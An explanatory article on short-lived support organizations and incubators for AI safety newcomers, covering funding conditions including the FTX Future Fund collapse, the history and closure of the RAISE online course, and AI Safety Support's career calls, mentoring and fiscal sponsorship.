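# Short-lived support organizations and incubators for newcomers to AI safety

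## Newcomers to AI safety, and who paid to help them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, especially very capable future systems that people might fail to control. The field depends on research and on field-building, which is work that increases the number or skill of the people in it. Since about 2017, small teams have done this by offering newcomers courses, career advice, mentors, pay to try research, and help founding organizations. Some teams formed support organizations, which help individuals enter AI safety through advice, community, mentoring or administration. Others ran incubators, which take in a few people for a limited time and try to turn them into independent researchers or founders. Several closed after a single round or within a few years.

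### What stood in a newcomer's way

The *Timeline of AI safety* shows that someone who wanted to work on AI safety full time in 2018 had few places to apply. Employers included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, OpenAI in San Francisco, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center started in 2021, and Redwood Research did not grow to any size until that year.

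Employers of this kind want evidence that an applicant can do research, which applicants usually get by working under a supervisor who sets a problem and criticizes the result. Most of the people able to supervise AI safety research worked at those same few organizations and had their own research to do. A newcomer without a supervisor could study alone and post the results on a forum, where they might get no response. Lack of feedback is a handicap in any science, but in experimental machine learning the experiments themselves provide some. Conceptual alignment research, the study of what the problem of aligning AI is and how it could be solved, proceeds mainly by argument and theory, so a person can spend a year on an idea that an experienced colleague would quickly have talked them out of.

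Newcomers' opportunities also depended on where they lived. In Berkeley or Oxford, a beginner could meet researchers at lunch. In Brazil or India there was hardly a local field to join, and young people there, who more often contribute to their families' bills, could less easily afford months of unpaid study. Existing help was also hard to find. The team behind *AISafety.com*, a directory of courses, communities, jobs and funders, built the site because people kept telling them they could not find the right resources. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of the field's grantmakers last updated in January 2025, describes lack of money as a barrier both for newcomers, who usually need it to begin, and for people already working in the field, who may have to stop without it.

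### Six kinds of help

The projects that tried to lower these barriers differ a good deal in what they do for a person.

| Kind of help | How it should work |
|---|---|
| Course | Beginners work through a fixed set of readings or exercises, often in a group, until they can follow current research. |
| Career call | An adviser talks with one person, learns their background and suggests a next step or an introduction. |
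| Mentoring | An experienced researcher follows a newcomer's project over weeks or months and criticizes the work. |
| Research incubator | A paid, time-limited program gives participants time, company and criticism, so that they leave with research directions of their own. |
| Founder incubator | A team looks for ideas for new organizations and for people to lead them, and helps those people start. |
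| Fiscal sponsorship | A registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own. |

Courses and incubators usually take people in cohorts that go through the program together. Fiscal sponsorship involves no teaching, but a small group with a plan and no legal entity often needs it to accept a charitable grant. Large projects use it too. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, EA Funds, which runs one of the main grantmakers described below, was a fiscally sponsored project of two Effective Ventures charities, one British and one American.

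A career call takes an adviser about an hour plus preparation, while a research incubator has to pay every participant for months. Each kind of program also depends on what comes after it. A career call helps only if there is somewhere to send the caller, a research incubator needs employers or grantmakers who will support its graduates, and a founder incubator needs a funder willing to back a new, unknown organization. If that next stage is missing, a program can do its own part well and still have few results.

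### Small grants from few funders

Newcomers could seldom pay for this support, and the organizations that might later employ them paid for little of it. The money came from philanthropy, most of it tied to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and longtermism is the view within it that gives great weight to humanity's long-run future.

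Three grantmakers were important throughout. Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds and passes on donors' money in many small grants. In 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over distributing money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the median AI safety grant at $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $46 million, SFF about $30 million and the LTFF about $4.3 million.

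For an individual or a project of two people, the LTFF was the natural funder to ask, especially after 2020, when, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, it shifted increasingly toward individuals while the two larger funders kept to established organizations. The funding overview offers a rule of thumb, drawn from the tax returns of two research nonprofits, that an employee costs an organization about twice their gross salary. A support organization may well spend less, but by this rule the median LTFF grant of $25,000 keeps one person on a $50,000 salary at work for three months, and the median SFF grant does so for a year. A founder with only a few months of runway (the time an organization can keep operating on the money it has) has to write the next application before the current grant has produced anything to put in it.

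Applying to all three funders did not give a project three independent chances. Open Philanthropy supplied 40 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022, and SFF had also given to the LTFF. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Linch (2023), writing as one of the LTFF's managers in an appeal for donations, wrote that small projects feared disagreeing with Open Philanthropy would hurt their chances of later funding, and that an independent fund should relieve that fear. The same appeal mentions information cascades, in which each decision-maker treats others' earlier decisions as evidence and gives less weight to their own judgment. For example, a funder with no time to examine a small project might see that another funder has turned it down, assume there was a reason, and decline too, so the project is refused twice after only one close examination.

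Funders' decisions also depended on one another. Linch explained that as long as Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF a fixed sum, an extra dollar from the public might lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Small donors therefore could not be sure that their gifts added anything, which made it harder to attract many of them.

### Expansion, collapse and shortage, 2021–2023

Money first became much easier to get. Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, largely because the price of the cryptocurrency ether rose, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. A far bigger source, the Future Fund, launched in February 2022. It was part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion (Fortune, 2022).

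*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million after four months, of which 76, worth $20 million, went to artificial intelligence. It moved this fast partly through "regranting", in which it gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and usually approved their proposals within 72 hours. Regrantors supported newcomers with more than 30 grants of $1,450 to $175,000 for talent development and career changes, and more than 20 of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

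Help at this level was also cheap. Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000. Together these came to about $2 million, less than 2 percent of the fund's money.

Getting money through the fund's open call was harder. The call drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, or 4 percent, although proposals close to the fund's priorities fared better. It also produced fewer founders with new projects than Beckstead and colleagues had hoped. Plenty of money and wide publicity had not attracted enough founders, which is one argument for founder incubators but also a sign of how hard their job is.

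The Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. Its whole team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter, they regretted "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Reynolds (2022) reported the letter in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy.

People who had won a grant but not yet received it lost the money. Those who had received it could be asked to return it, because lawyers for a bankrupt company can demand back payments it made before it failed, in order to repay creditors. FTX's new management announced that it would go to court to recover gifts that recipients did not return voluntarily. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarizing a Reuters report, wrote that some university researchers were left without promised funds while others tried to repay grants before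 anyone could order them to (ABI, 2023). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* notes that grantees had to return many of the donations made after 11 August 2022, three months before the bankruptcy filing. Founders who set their grants aside in case they had to return them could not spend that money on their work.

The risk to small grantees became clearer only in 2024, when a court-appointed examiner reported on the FTX bankruptcy. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, highlights the passage on charity. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations, went after the largest first, and recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. They concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would cost more than it recovered. The post adds that many people with grants under $50,000 had still received demand letters. The lawyers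 probably took little from newcomers and the people helping them, but those recipients could not have known this in the winter of 2022.

Other grantmakers also seem to have slowed down in those months. For a project with little money in reserve, a late approval can have the same effect as a rejection, because the staff may have found other work by the time the grant arrives.

The pressure then reached the LTFF, which paid out $12 million in 2022 and $6.67 million in 2023. In their 2023 appeal, the fund's managers said they wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, with $1 million a month going to grants and the rest to a share of running costs. Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing a fixed amount and instead offered to add two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million. That left $2.7 million to raise from other donors, and past trends suggested they would give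 about $700,000. Linch attributed the low donations mostly to the FTX crash, which had left other organizations short of money and competing for the same gifts, and partly to falling technology stocks and cryptocurrencies.

The new arrangement with Open Philanthropy came about because both sides wanted more distance between them, Open Philanthropy partly to limit risks to its reputation. They happened to separate in a year when replacement donors were scarce and demand for funding was growing, partly because of successful field-building. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, said that many participants in SERI MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, were applying for money to continue what they had started there. Habryka thought these applications were better than usual, and urgent. Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications as a guest manager, wanted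 to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support far fewer.

By 13 September 2023 the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, though it could still have made good use of more. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December, according to an update to the *EA Funds organisational update*. Several new funders had also appeared. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimated that four of them, including Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, were committing a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023, though it was unclear how much of this was additional money. Lightspeed received about 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network, another new funder, received about 500.

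These dates help in judging whether a program closed for lack of money. A program that ran out of money between November 2022 and the autumn of 2023 did so during a real and unusual shortage. A general shortage cannot explain a closure in 2021 or the first half of 2022, when funding was easier to get than it had ever been. For later years, the field's total funding is not enough to tell whether a program closed for lack of money. Coefficient Giving gave AI safety about $400 million in 2025, according to an estimate by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, while the LTFF gave about $3 million.

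### What the record consists of

Most of what is known about the closed programs comes from post-mortems, which are published accounts, usually by the founders, of why a project ended and what they learned. The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, collects them under the heading *Postmortems & retrospectives*, in a long list that also includes conference reports, student groups and yearly reviews of programs still running. Readers evidently value the accounts of closures, since the announcement that the Center for Effective Aid Policy had shut down drew 563 points, among the highest scores on the list. Founders who don't write one probably lack the time rather than fear a bad reception. A careful account takes days or weeks of work at a point when nobody is paying for it.

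EA Ventures began in the mid-2010s under the Centre for Effective Altruism. It invited new projects to apply and promised to connect them with donors. It had an elaborate model for scoring applications but had not secured the money to fund them. It seems to have made only two grants, one toward the AI safety work of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of $19,000 to a policy group. It then stopped operating, and its web address led to the Centre's site. Several people asked for a post-mortem, but none appeared. Lessons shared in a recorded panel discussion included that a grantmaking project should secure its funding first, and that good entrepreneurs had been much harder to find than expected.

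The Centre's next attempt, EA Grants, did line up money before it invited applications. But it announced millions of dollars more than it paid out, and late payments put some recipients in financial difficulty. Critics say the Centre would have known not to promise too much if it had written a post-mortem of EA Ventures. They may be right, though an organization can also read a good post-mortem and repeat the mistake. Outsiders trying to learn from EA Ventures today have only an hour of video and some forum comments.

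The founders who did write about their programs know well what they did and how tired they were. They know much less about why a funder said no, and funders rarely explain. A commenter under *Arkose is closing*, the 2025 announcement by a nonprofit that held career calls with machine learning researchers, accepted that grantmakers have good reasons for keeping quiet about rejections but regretted how little insight this leaves. Founders may also need the same few funders for their next project, which gives them a reason to write gently about the last refusal. Founders who write a post-mortem within weeks of closing can't yet know what became of the participants. Counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, is even harder to judge. Even the LTFF, when choosing past grants to show to donors, conceded that most would probably have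 been funded elsewhere in some form.

A list of every closure, written up or not, would correct for some of this, and AISafety.com has something like one in its map of the field's organizations and projects. The team announced the map's second version in *Map of AI Safety v2* and said that discontinued projects would have their own "graveyard". The announcement sorts the map's entries into 16 categories, including career support and training, but doesn't give the number of discontinued projects, either in total or by category.

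Even an exact number would not give a failure rate, which requires a list of every project ever started, with its opening and closing dates. The map lists only what its volunteers and readers happened to notice. The team unintentionally left the Tarbell fellowship for journalists out of *Map of AI Safety v2*, and added it after a reader asked about the omission. A course that three people ran for one winter in 2018 is easier to miss than a live organization, whose staff will ask to be listed. Bryce Robertson, who helps run the site, has since described thorough sweeps of its lists every few months, which should catch recent closures better than old ones.

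It is also hard to say which programs have closed. In March 2026 the map still listed AI Safety Support, a support organization founded in 2020, among its live entries, as the host of a list of links. A program that planned a single cohort and ran it has ended without failing, and one that merged into a larger organization may survive under another name. About 40 of the map's live entries had training and education as their main category. Many were only a few years old, and a program that opened last year has had little chance to close. A fair closure rate would be based on all the programs that began in a given year and how many were still running three or five years later.

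The map has relied on the same sort of funding as the projects in its graveyard. The nonprofit Nonlinear paid for the first version in 2023 with a one-off bounty. In a reply under *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, the map's maker said they knew of no plan to fund it after that. Volunteers built the wider site, and one of them, Søren Elverlin, covered costs himself. The site later obtained about $100,000 a year from SFF, which pays for one full-time and one part-time salary.

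## RAISE: an online course that closed in 2019

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was an early attempt to build an online course that would teach beginners enough to follow current AI safety research. Toon Alfrink started it in the Netherlands in 2017 and stopped two years later. In his *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), he says that when he started, he was a bachelor's student with 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, no committed co-founder, no connections to funders and little technical understanding of the field. He had recently visited Berkeley, where people were talking about a prediction that the singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, was 15 years away, and he felt he had to act at once.

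Alfrink published his first plan as *Announcing AASAA* (2017); the letters stood for Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. He had met people who were willing to change careers but had to learn each idea from the paper that introduced it, with nobody to answer questions and no assurance of a job at the end. He thought a course with clear steps and good explanations would make this easier and less lonely. He then planned to use the course to persuade universities to teach the subject. He admitted in the comments under the announcement that this second phase was still vague, and mentions of it soon stopped. When a commenter asked in early 2018 why RAISE did not help doctoral students in computer science instead, RAISE replied that both approaches were valid but that changing academia would take too much effort.

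### From volunteers to a paid team

The volunteers began with corrigibility, the property of an AI system that does not resist being corrected or switched off. They found nine papers on it. According to the project's wiki page, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a study group met weekly to summarize the papers, draw mind maps of the ideas, divide the material into short videos and draft a script for each. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, revised the scripts and filmed them in pieces of three to six minutes. The group then met again to write exercises for each piece and try out one another's.

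More than 80 people signed up to help, but Alfrink could not get most of them to turn up consistently. *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity*, the team's appeal for donations in early 2018, lists the problems this caused. Someone had to introduce each new volunteer to the work, nobody could predict who would attend the next meeting, and judging the quality of a stranger's summaries took time. The first lesson took about three months, with each volunteer working around four hours a week. At that pace, the team expected to take six months to finish corrigibility and more than five years to cover the whole field. They asked for $30,000 to cover a year, and another $30,000 if donors were willing, so that they could hire someone to run content development and finish within two years.

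RAISE gradually moved to paying people. Its funding came partly from a few prominent AI safety organizations that thought the project might prove very valuable, and it supported about one full-time equivalent at a fairly low wage. RAISE never had more than two months of runway. Alfrink spent nearly all his time on fundraising and administration while others wrote the lessons, and he could not review much of what they wrote.

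The team nevertheless took on a second course. Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built a guide to the mathematics behind AI safety in 2015 and then abandoned it. RAISE adopted it in April 2018, as the team explained in *Soon a weekly AI safety prerequisites module on LessWrong*, a discussion forum where much of the field's work appears. Each module pointed to textbook chapters on subjects such as logic, set theory and computability, and added exercises for students to check what they knew. The team planned to publish one module a week but soon switched to one every two weeks because it did not want to cut corners. By the end, the online version covered 13 of the 20 levels in the guide's main path, and none of them dealt with machine learning.

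About a year into the project, RAISE found a cheaper way to employ people. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside town with very low living costs, gave free or subsidized rooms and meals to people working on effective altruism projects. By its own figures, it could house and feed a resident for less than £6,000 a year. Four people therefore cost less than £24,000, close to what RAISE had asked donors for to fund a year. The team grew to about four full-time equivalents, and output rose sharply. Davide Zagami, a computer engineering graduate who was teaching himself AI safety, led content development. Hoagy Cunningham, who had studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, adapted existing texts and wrote exercises. Alfrink still divided his time, and in January 2019 EA Hotel listed him as also managing the building part time.

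RAISE announced its first full version in February 2019, with two tracks that would each take a student one day a week. One track, which the team wrote from research papers, covered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. The other, largely adapted from essays by the researcher Paul Christiano, covered iterated distillation and amplification, his proposal in which a person works with copies of an AI system on hard tasks and the next system learns to imitate the whole group. The team kept to its timetable, posting the last part of the Christiano track on 28 March and the last of eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning on 22 April.

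### Two refusals

In April the team tested whether people learned anything from the course. One of its funders had allowed a month for this. Few people took part, their results varied widely, and the team measured their knowledge only after the lessons. The test found no benefit, but the team said it was too weak to detect one. The software also collected too little data to show how many students were using the material or where they got stuck.

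A major AI safety research organization, which asked Alfrink not to name it, then ended its experimental support for RAISE, and the LTFF declined a grant request. When Alfrink asked what version of RAISE they would fund, they replied, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the aim but that the course was not coming together well enough to justify more work on it. He received a tentative offer of a personal grant to step back and think about what AI safety needed, but declined it for the sake of his career. RAISE stopped in June 2019. Alfrink said he had run out of money, had come to think the project was less important than he had believed, and was tired.

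The three reasons are hard to separate because each made the others worse. Alfrink had two months of money, so he had to keep raising more and had no time to review the lessons. Unreviewed lessons were less likely to impress the researchers whose opinion the funders relied on. Short grants also pushed the team toward quick results, including a test with a one-month deadline that could hardly have produced convincing evidence. Two years of this would tire most people. Once the course was public, Alfrink could no longer tell himself that doubters would be convinced when they saw it, so the refusals cut off the project's income and also changed his mind about it.

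But lack of money explains less of the course's closure than it first seems to. The LTFF did not appear short of funds to the RAISE team, and it was willing to pay for teaching in the field, since it gave Miles a grant to keep making educational material about AI safety. The offer of a personal grant suggests that someone was also willing to pay Alfrink, though for different work. Funders had money but chose not to spend it on this course. Thin funding probably harmed the course earlier, when a year of secure funding would have let its founder supervise the content.

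In March 2019, days after the first lessons appeared, Alfrink wrote *EA is vetting-constrained*. He suspected that new projects struggled because grantmakers had too few staff to examine them, and estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organizations could put money to good use. He first published the post anonymously because he did not want to endanger projects he was involved in by criticizing their potential funders. One new project had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not answered when he wrote.

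Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. One with experience at Open Philanthropy thought the remaining projects needed more than money, because many had inexperienced teams or vague ideas and someone would have to advise them or help them change direction. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to examine more. The theory does not explain well why RAISE itself was refused, since the funders had a definite opinion of the course and discussed it with Alfrink. Their advice might have been more useful a year earlier, and in his post-mortem Alfrink advises founders to seek out insiders early, even when they feel like an out-group.

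### The plan to become consultants

Before RAISE closed, the team concluded from its conversation with an LTFF grantmaker that it had been wrong to think it needed concrete results to be taken seriously. On 3 June 2019 it announced that it would change direction and spend the next year consulting on AI safety education. It had counted 30 organizations involved in AI safety, some of which did not know of each other. RAISE would advise grantmakers on training researchers, advise students on how to learn quickly, suggest projects to founders, and help research organizations recruit. It also invited one or two more people to join, with free lodging at the hotel but no promise of a salary.

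The grantmaker replied publicly that this was close to the opposite of what they had meant. They had advised the team to work out for itself what would have to happen for AI to go well, but under the new plan it would tell other people what to do. They had worried all along that RAISE was telling students what to learn before it understood the problems, and they thought the consulting plan was possibly worse than the course. They also warned against turning to coordination for lack of a way to make progress on research, since coordinating people takes just as much specialist knowledge.

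Another commenter thought the advice was hard to follow. Even people who had thought about AI risk for many years might not know what needed to happen, the commenter argued, and nothing in the short term would show whether a newcomer's theory was any good. People who only wanted to look thoughtful could pass for people who were thinking, so it might be safer to suggest small, concrete projects. This objection seems fair. The grantmaker was asking a team with almost no money to spend months on work that no other funder could readily judge, and the tentative personal grant would have helped only Alfrink. But the objection doesn't justify the consulting plan, which needed expertise the team didn't yet have. The team said it would revise the plan, and by mid-July it had dropped all its projects.

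### Whether able people need a course

Critics later raised other doubts about RAISE, the most damaging being that the team had no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background it was trying to teach. One critic, who liked Alfrink and thought the project had promise, believed this led the team to teach obvious things instead of useful ones. The wiki page's list of jobs from January 2018 supports the criticism. People with full responsibility for the project needed only a "superficial" technical understanding, and members of the study group needed none. Only the content developer, who would check everyone else's work, needed a near-complete understanding, and nobody held that job.

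In *Looking for AI safety experts to provide high level guidance*, RAISE asked researchers for a good structure for each part of the course and a list of papers to base it on, with the option of commenting on scripts as well. Researchers readily suggested topics, but an inexperienced writer cannot learn from a list of topics which parts of a paper matter or which have since turned out to be wrong. A commenter on *Announcing AASAA* had raised a related worry, saying that the best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained things part time. Using researchers' own texts, as the Christiano track did, would have avoided some of these problems. In 2021 Alfrink said the newer Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course was succeeding because it relied on existing materials.

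An insider also questioned RAISE's aim, telling Alfrink that the field needed to grow in quality more than in numbers and already had plenty of low-quality research. Alfrink accepted this and concluded that lowering the bar for a research-level understanding would not help. He may have conceded too much, because a clear explanation makes a given standard easier to reach without lowering it and leaves the student more time for research. But RAISE had promised to increase the number of researchers, perhaps doubling it, according to its wiki page. Those extra researchers would have needed experienced people to criticize their work, which a course does not provide.

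One critic went further and argued that anyone capable of contributing much would not need help entering the field. The critic said the most valuable work would open up new lines of research, which is hard to teach. RAISE would probably produce people like the typical researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the critic thought, whereas the institute needed exceptional ones. Someone answered that typical MIRI researchers were already exceptional. The critic replied that RAISE's graduates might look good enough to hire without being any more productive than the average researcher there, and that if MIRI chose well among applicants, it would not hire them.

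This argument assumes that people able to do important research also have the means and temperament to become researchers without help. RAISE's founding documents rejected that assumption, arguing that the field's first researchers were unusually tolerant of risk and that others just as able might not give up a salary for an uncertain year of study. Neither side knew how many such people there were. Established researchers rarely met the able people who had given up, and Alfrink, who had met many aspiring researchers, couldn't know which of them would have done good work.

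The objection is stronger against the mathematics guide. When RAISE announced it, commenters said that a bachelor's degree in mathematics or computer science probably gave enough background already, and that graduate school mattered mainly as research training. They allowed that a curated list might suit people with jobs who had left university. Another critic of RAISE supported helping newcomers catch up but saw little use in more mathematical knowledge. This critic thought researchers needed mathematical thinking, such as the ability to prove Pythagoras's theorem from first principles, and that knowing what the theorem states was worth much less. The guide had proof-writing exercises, but it could not correct students' proofs as a teacher would.

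There are no usable test results, so the only evidence of the course's effect comes from a few people at the hotel. Chris Leong read RAISE's lessons there, along with a book and several series of forum posts, and went on to publish his own research on the theory of how AI systems should reason. He also lived among people working on AI safety, so it is unclear how much the course contributed. Zagami expected that without the hotel he would have taken a software job in Italy and studied AI safety slowly and alone, if at all. He spent his first months at the hotel writing RAISE's lessons. After RAISE closed, he attended AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers do research in teams, and co-wrote a workshop paper on wireheading, in which an AI system interferes with its own reward signal.

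## AI Safety Support: career calls, community and administration, 2020–2023

AI Safety Support (AISS) began less than a year after RAISE stopped. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn, who had both organized events such as AI Safety Camp, put up a website in May 2020 and registered an association in Australia that October. They asked people what was holding them back and tried to help, whether they needed an adviser, a study partner, a mentor or a charity that could receive a grant for them. RAISE, by contrast, had tried to teach every beginner the same material.

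CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), a profile that draws on Australia's charity register, lists "helping instead of vetting" among the organization's principles. People did not have to prove their worth or agree with the founders about AI to get help, so AISS could help newcomers whom employers and grantmakers would have passed over. This probably also made fundraising harder, because AISS could not show funders a group of impressive people it had selected, as a selective program can.

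### What a newcomer could use

Anyone could book a free call with either founder. The founders said they didn't have all the answers but could probably give a newcomer a better map of the possible careers. Callers may have heard advice like that in *Uncommon career advice*, a set of notes Hepburn published after AISS closed. He tells students to draft an application for a job they might want years later, because the gaps in the draft show them what to work on. He also thinks people should apply more often than they feel ready to, since applying is a skill. He writes that employers mostly reject people for failing to demonstrate an ability, even though some of those people have it.

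The online discussion days started in June 2020 and took place twice a month, once at an hour that suited the Americas and once at an hour that suited Asia. People in Europe and Africa could join either. Each lasted three and a half hours and included a talk, an icebreaker and small-group discussions. Anyone with an unfinished idea could offer to present it. The founders thought early ideas were best discussed live, and that forum posts and papers should come later. Newcomers far from Berkeley or Oxford could get some criticism before spending months on a bad idea, although much of that criticism probably came from people nearly as new.

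AISS also matched newcomers with mentors. Sign-ups for the first round closed on 30 November 2020, and mentoring was to start in January at the earliest. The founders accepted third-year doctoral students and independent researchers with a few publications as mentors, reasoning that they already counted as senior in such a young field. This was a sensible way around the shortage of supervisors, but it worked less well for experienced people. AISS warned them that it would struggle to find mentors who knew more than they did. In May 2021 Linsefors expected to run a second round but had no date for it.

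Between events, people could talk on the AI Alignment Slack, which Andrei Alexandru had created and AISS helped grow. It had channels for finding study partners, for particular research areas and for applying to graduate school. The founders hoped that applicants who talked to each other would end up in the same departments and have company during their doctorates. AISS also kept a calendar of online events, sent a newsletter and maintained a long page of links to study guides, research agendas and other resources.

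Free health coaching was a more unusual service. A coach named Shay had already been seeing people who worked on AI safety, and in December 2021 a donation through AISS allowed her to take on many more. Shay, who was not a doctor, helped clients with things such as sleep, stress, concentration and exercise. One client with two years of fatigue and joint problems credited her with finding the cause. AISS justified such help by arguing that healthy researchers do better research.

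AISS offered fiscal sponsorship because its founders had needed it themselves. In 2020 they had two pledges, one from Canada and one from the United States, that were conditional on the gifts being tax-deductible for the donors. An Australian association could not offer that, so Rethink Charity took the donations for AISS. AISS later set up its own charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, which took donations for other people's projects. One user was discussing with AISS whether it could arrange to sponsor British work visas within a year or two.

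In January 2023 Hepburn made public a tool that his team had been using during career calls. *Announcing aisafety.training* describes it as a list of AI safety programs, conferences and other events, which visitors could view as a table, a timeline or a set of application deadlines. They could submit missing events through a form and sign up for daily or weekly email updates. Newcomers had mostly learned of such programs by word of mouth, which favored people who already knew someone in the field. Organizers could also use the list to avoid scheduling events at the same time.

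AISS doesn't seem to have published how many calls it held, how many mentors it matched or what became of the people it advised. CivicGraph lists the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff and ten volunteers in the charity's 2023 accounts. The only evidence of its results is the thanks that users left when it closed. One had used the fiscal sponsorship, coaching, newsletter and Slack, and suspected that other useful things had come from AISS without their knowing it. Another thought it was most valuable for people without close connections to the field's inner circles. These users got something from AISS, but people who found a call useless had little reason to come back and say so.

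A record of who called, what the adviser suggested and what the person did next would have taken little effort to keep, and would have given a funder more evidence than the warm comments did. Even good records would not have settled the counterfactual impact, and a person whom an adviser talked out of an unsuitable career would look like a failure in most counts.

### The survey of career bottlenecks

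Early in 2021, AISS asked people who were interested in AI safety what obstacles they faced. It advertised the survey widely, and Linsefors guessed from the timing of the answers that about half came from the audience of Robert Miles, the video maker who had worked with RAISE, so the respondents may have been newer to the field than the people who usually came to AISS.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later compared survey answers from people in universities and people in industry. Of these, 31 academics and 89 people in industry answered a question about what would help them. The academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews and research problems to work on. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability to employers. They also worried more about funding, probably because an engineer would have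 to give up a salary, while a doctoral student often already has a stipend. Both groups were small and self-selected, so the results can't be generalized to all newcomers.

In a comment on the analysis, Linsefors wrote from memory that a substantial share of respondents, perhaps between 20 and 70 percent, had asked for help that already existed. Even 20 percent would be good news for a small support organization, because one respondent in five would have needed little more than a link. It would also support the decision to spend time on lists and calls, since a new course or program would not have helped people who hadn't heard of the existing ones.

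She answered many of the requests herself, first by email and then in *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*. When people asked for online courses with quizzes, she sent them to one, probably RAISE's, whose lessons still worked although its makers had run out of money. She told people who wanted computing power about a Google program that gave free access to specialized chips. She referred people who had trouble organizing their work to Shay and two other coaching services.

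AISS couldn't provide everything people asked for. One person wanted decent pay, job security and to see the results of their work. Linsefors replied that junior researchers didn't get job security, and that someone who needed it could first earn money in a better-paid field and later use the savings to fund their own research or someone else's. Others asked what employers were looking for. She told them that having their own research ideas mattered most, and that even internships often required a research proposal. This advice was honest, but it left beginners to work out the hardest step themselves. Career calls also depended on other organizations, because an adviser could explain where the jobs were but couldn't create any.

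Linsefors published only the wishes she had a useful reply to. A reader asked whether AISS would release the rest, which might have been more valuable to funders as a list of things nobody yet provided.

She never analyzed the survey in full, because she had to leave AISS a few months later. She described the circumstances as "pretty bad" but said nobody working for AISS was at fault. She was still writing on its behalf at the end of May 2021, so she probably left in the middle of that year or later in it. Hepburn then ran AISS, which two people had founded and which still depended on one grant after another.

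### A charity with millions and a team without money

At first the founders lived on small donations. By November 2020 both had worked mostly on AISS for about half a year. They asked for support through the donation sites Patreon and Ko-fi, explaining that they couldn't do the work alongside other jobs or charge the people they helped, who were mostly students with little or no income. A larger donation they had been counting on was late, and they did not know when it would arrive. They had earlier put new projects, including the survey, on hold until they had enough money for at least a year.

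AISS then received larger grants, three of which the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists as received by July 2022. AISS also administered the money for SERI MATS, a mentoring program for new researchers, and later received much larger sums for it. *AI Safety Support* (2022), from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, covers the third MATS cohort, and Open Philanthropy described the grants for the fourth. Open Philanthropy (2024) and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2024) cover the later ones.

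| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | SFF | $200,000 | AISS |
| July 2021 | LTFF (EA Funds) | $25,000 | AISS |
| By July 2022 | Future Fund | $200,000 | AISS |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,538,000 | MATS, third cohort |
| Before November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,240,840 | MATS, fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $732,631 | MATS |
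| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,381,609 | MATS |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $709,567 | MATS extension |

The three grants to AISS, from three funders, total $425,000, or about $140,000 a year from mid-2020 to mid-2023. If each employee costs twice their salary, that would pay for one person on $50,000 and part of a second. Open Philanthropy's grants for the third MATS cohort alone were more than three times AISS's total.

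The charity's accounts therefore give a misleading picture of the services. CivicGraph shows revenue of $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. But the charity passed on $2.1 million in 2022 and $4.7 million in 2023, nearly all of it abroad. At the end of the 2023 accounts it had $1.2 million in assets but only $27,000 after liabilities, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. The money belonged to the sponsored projects, so Hepburn could not have used a MATS grant to pay for career calls. Any income the charity earned from administration evidently did not cover them either.

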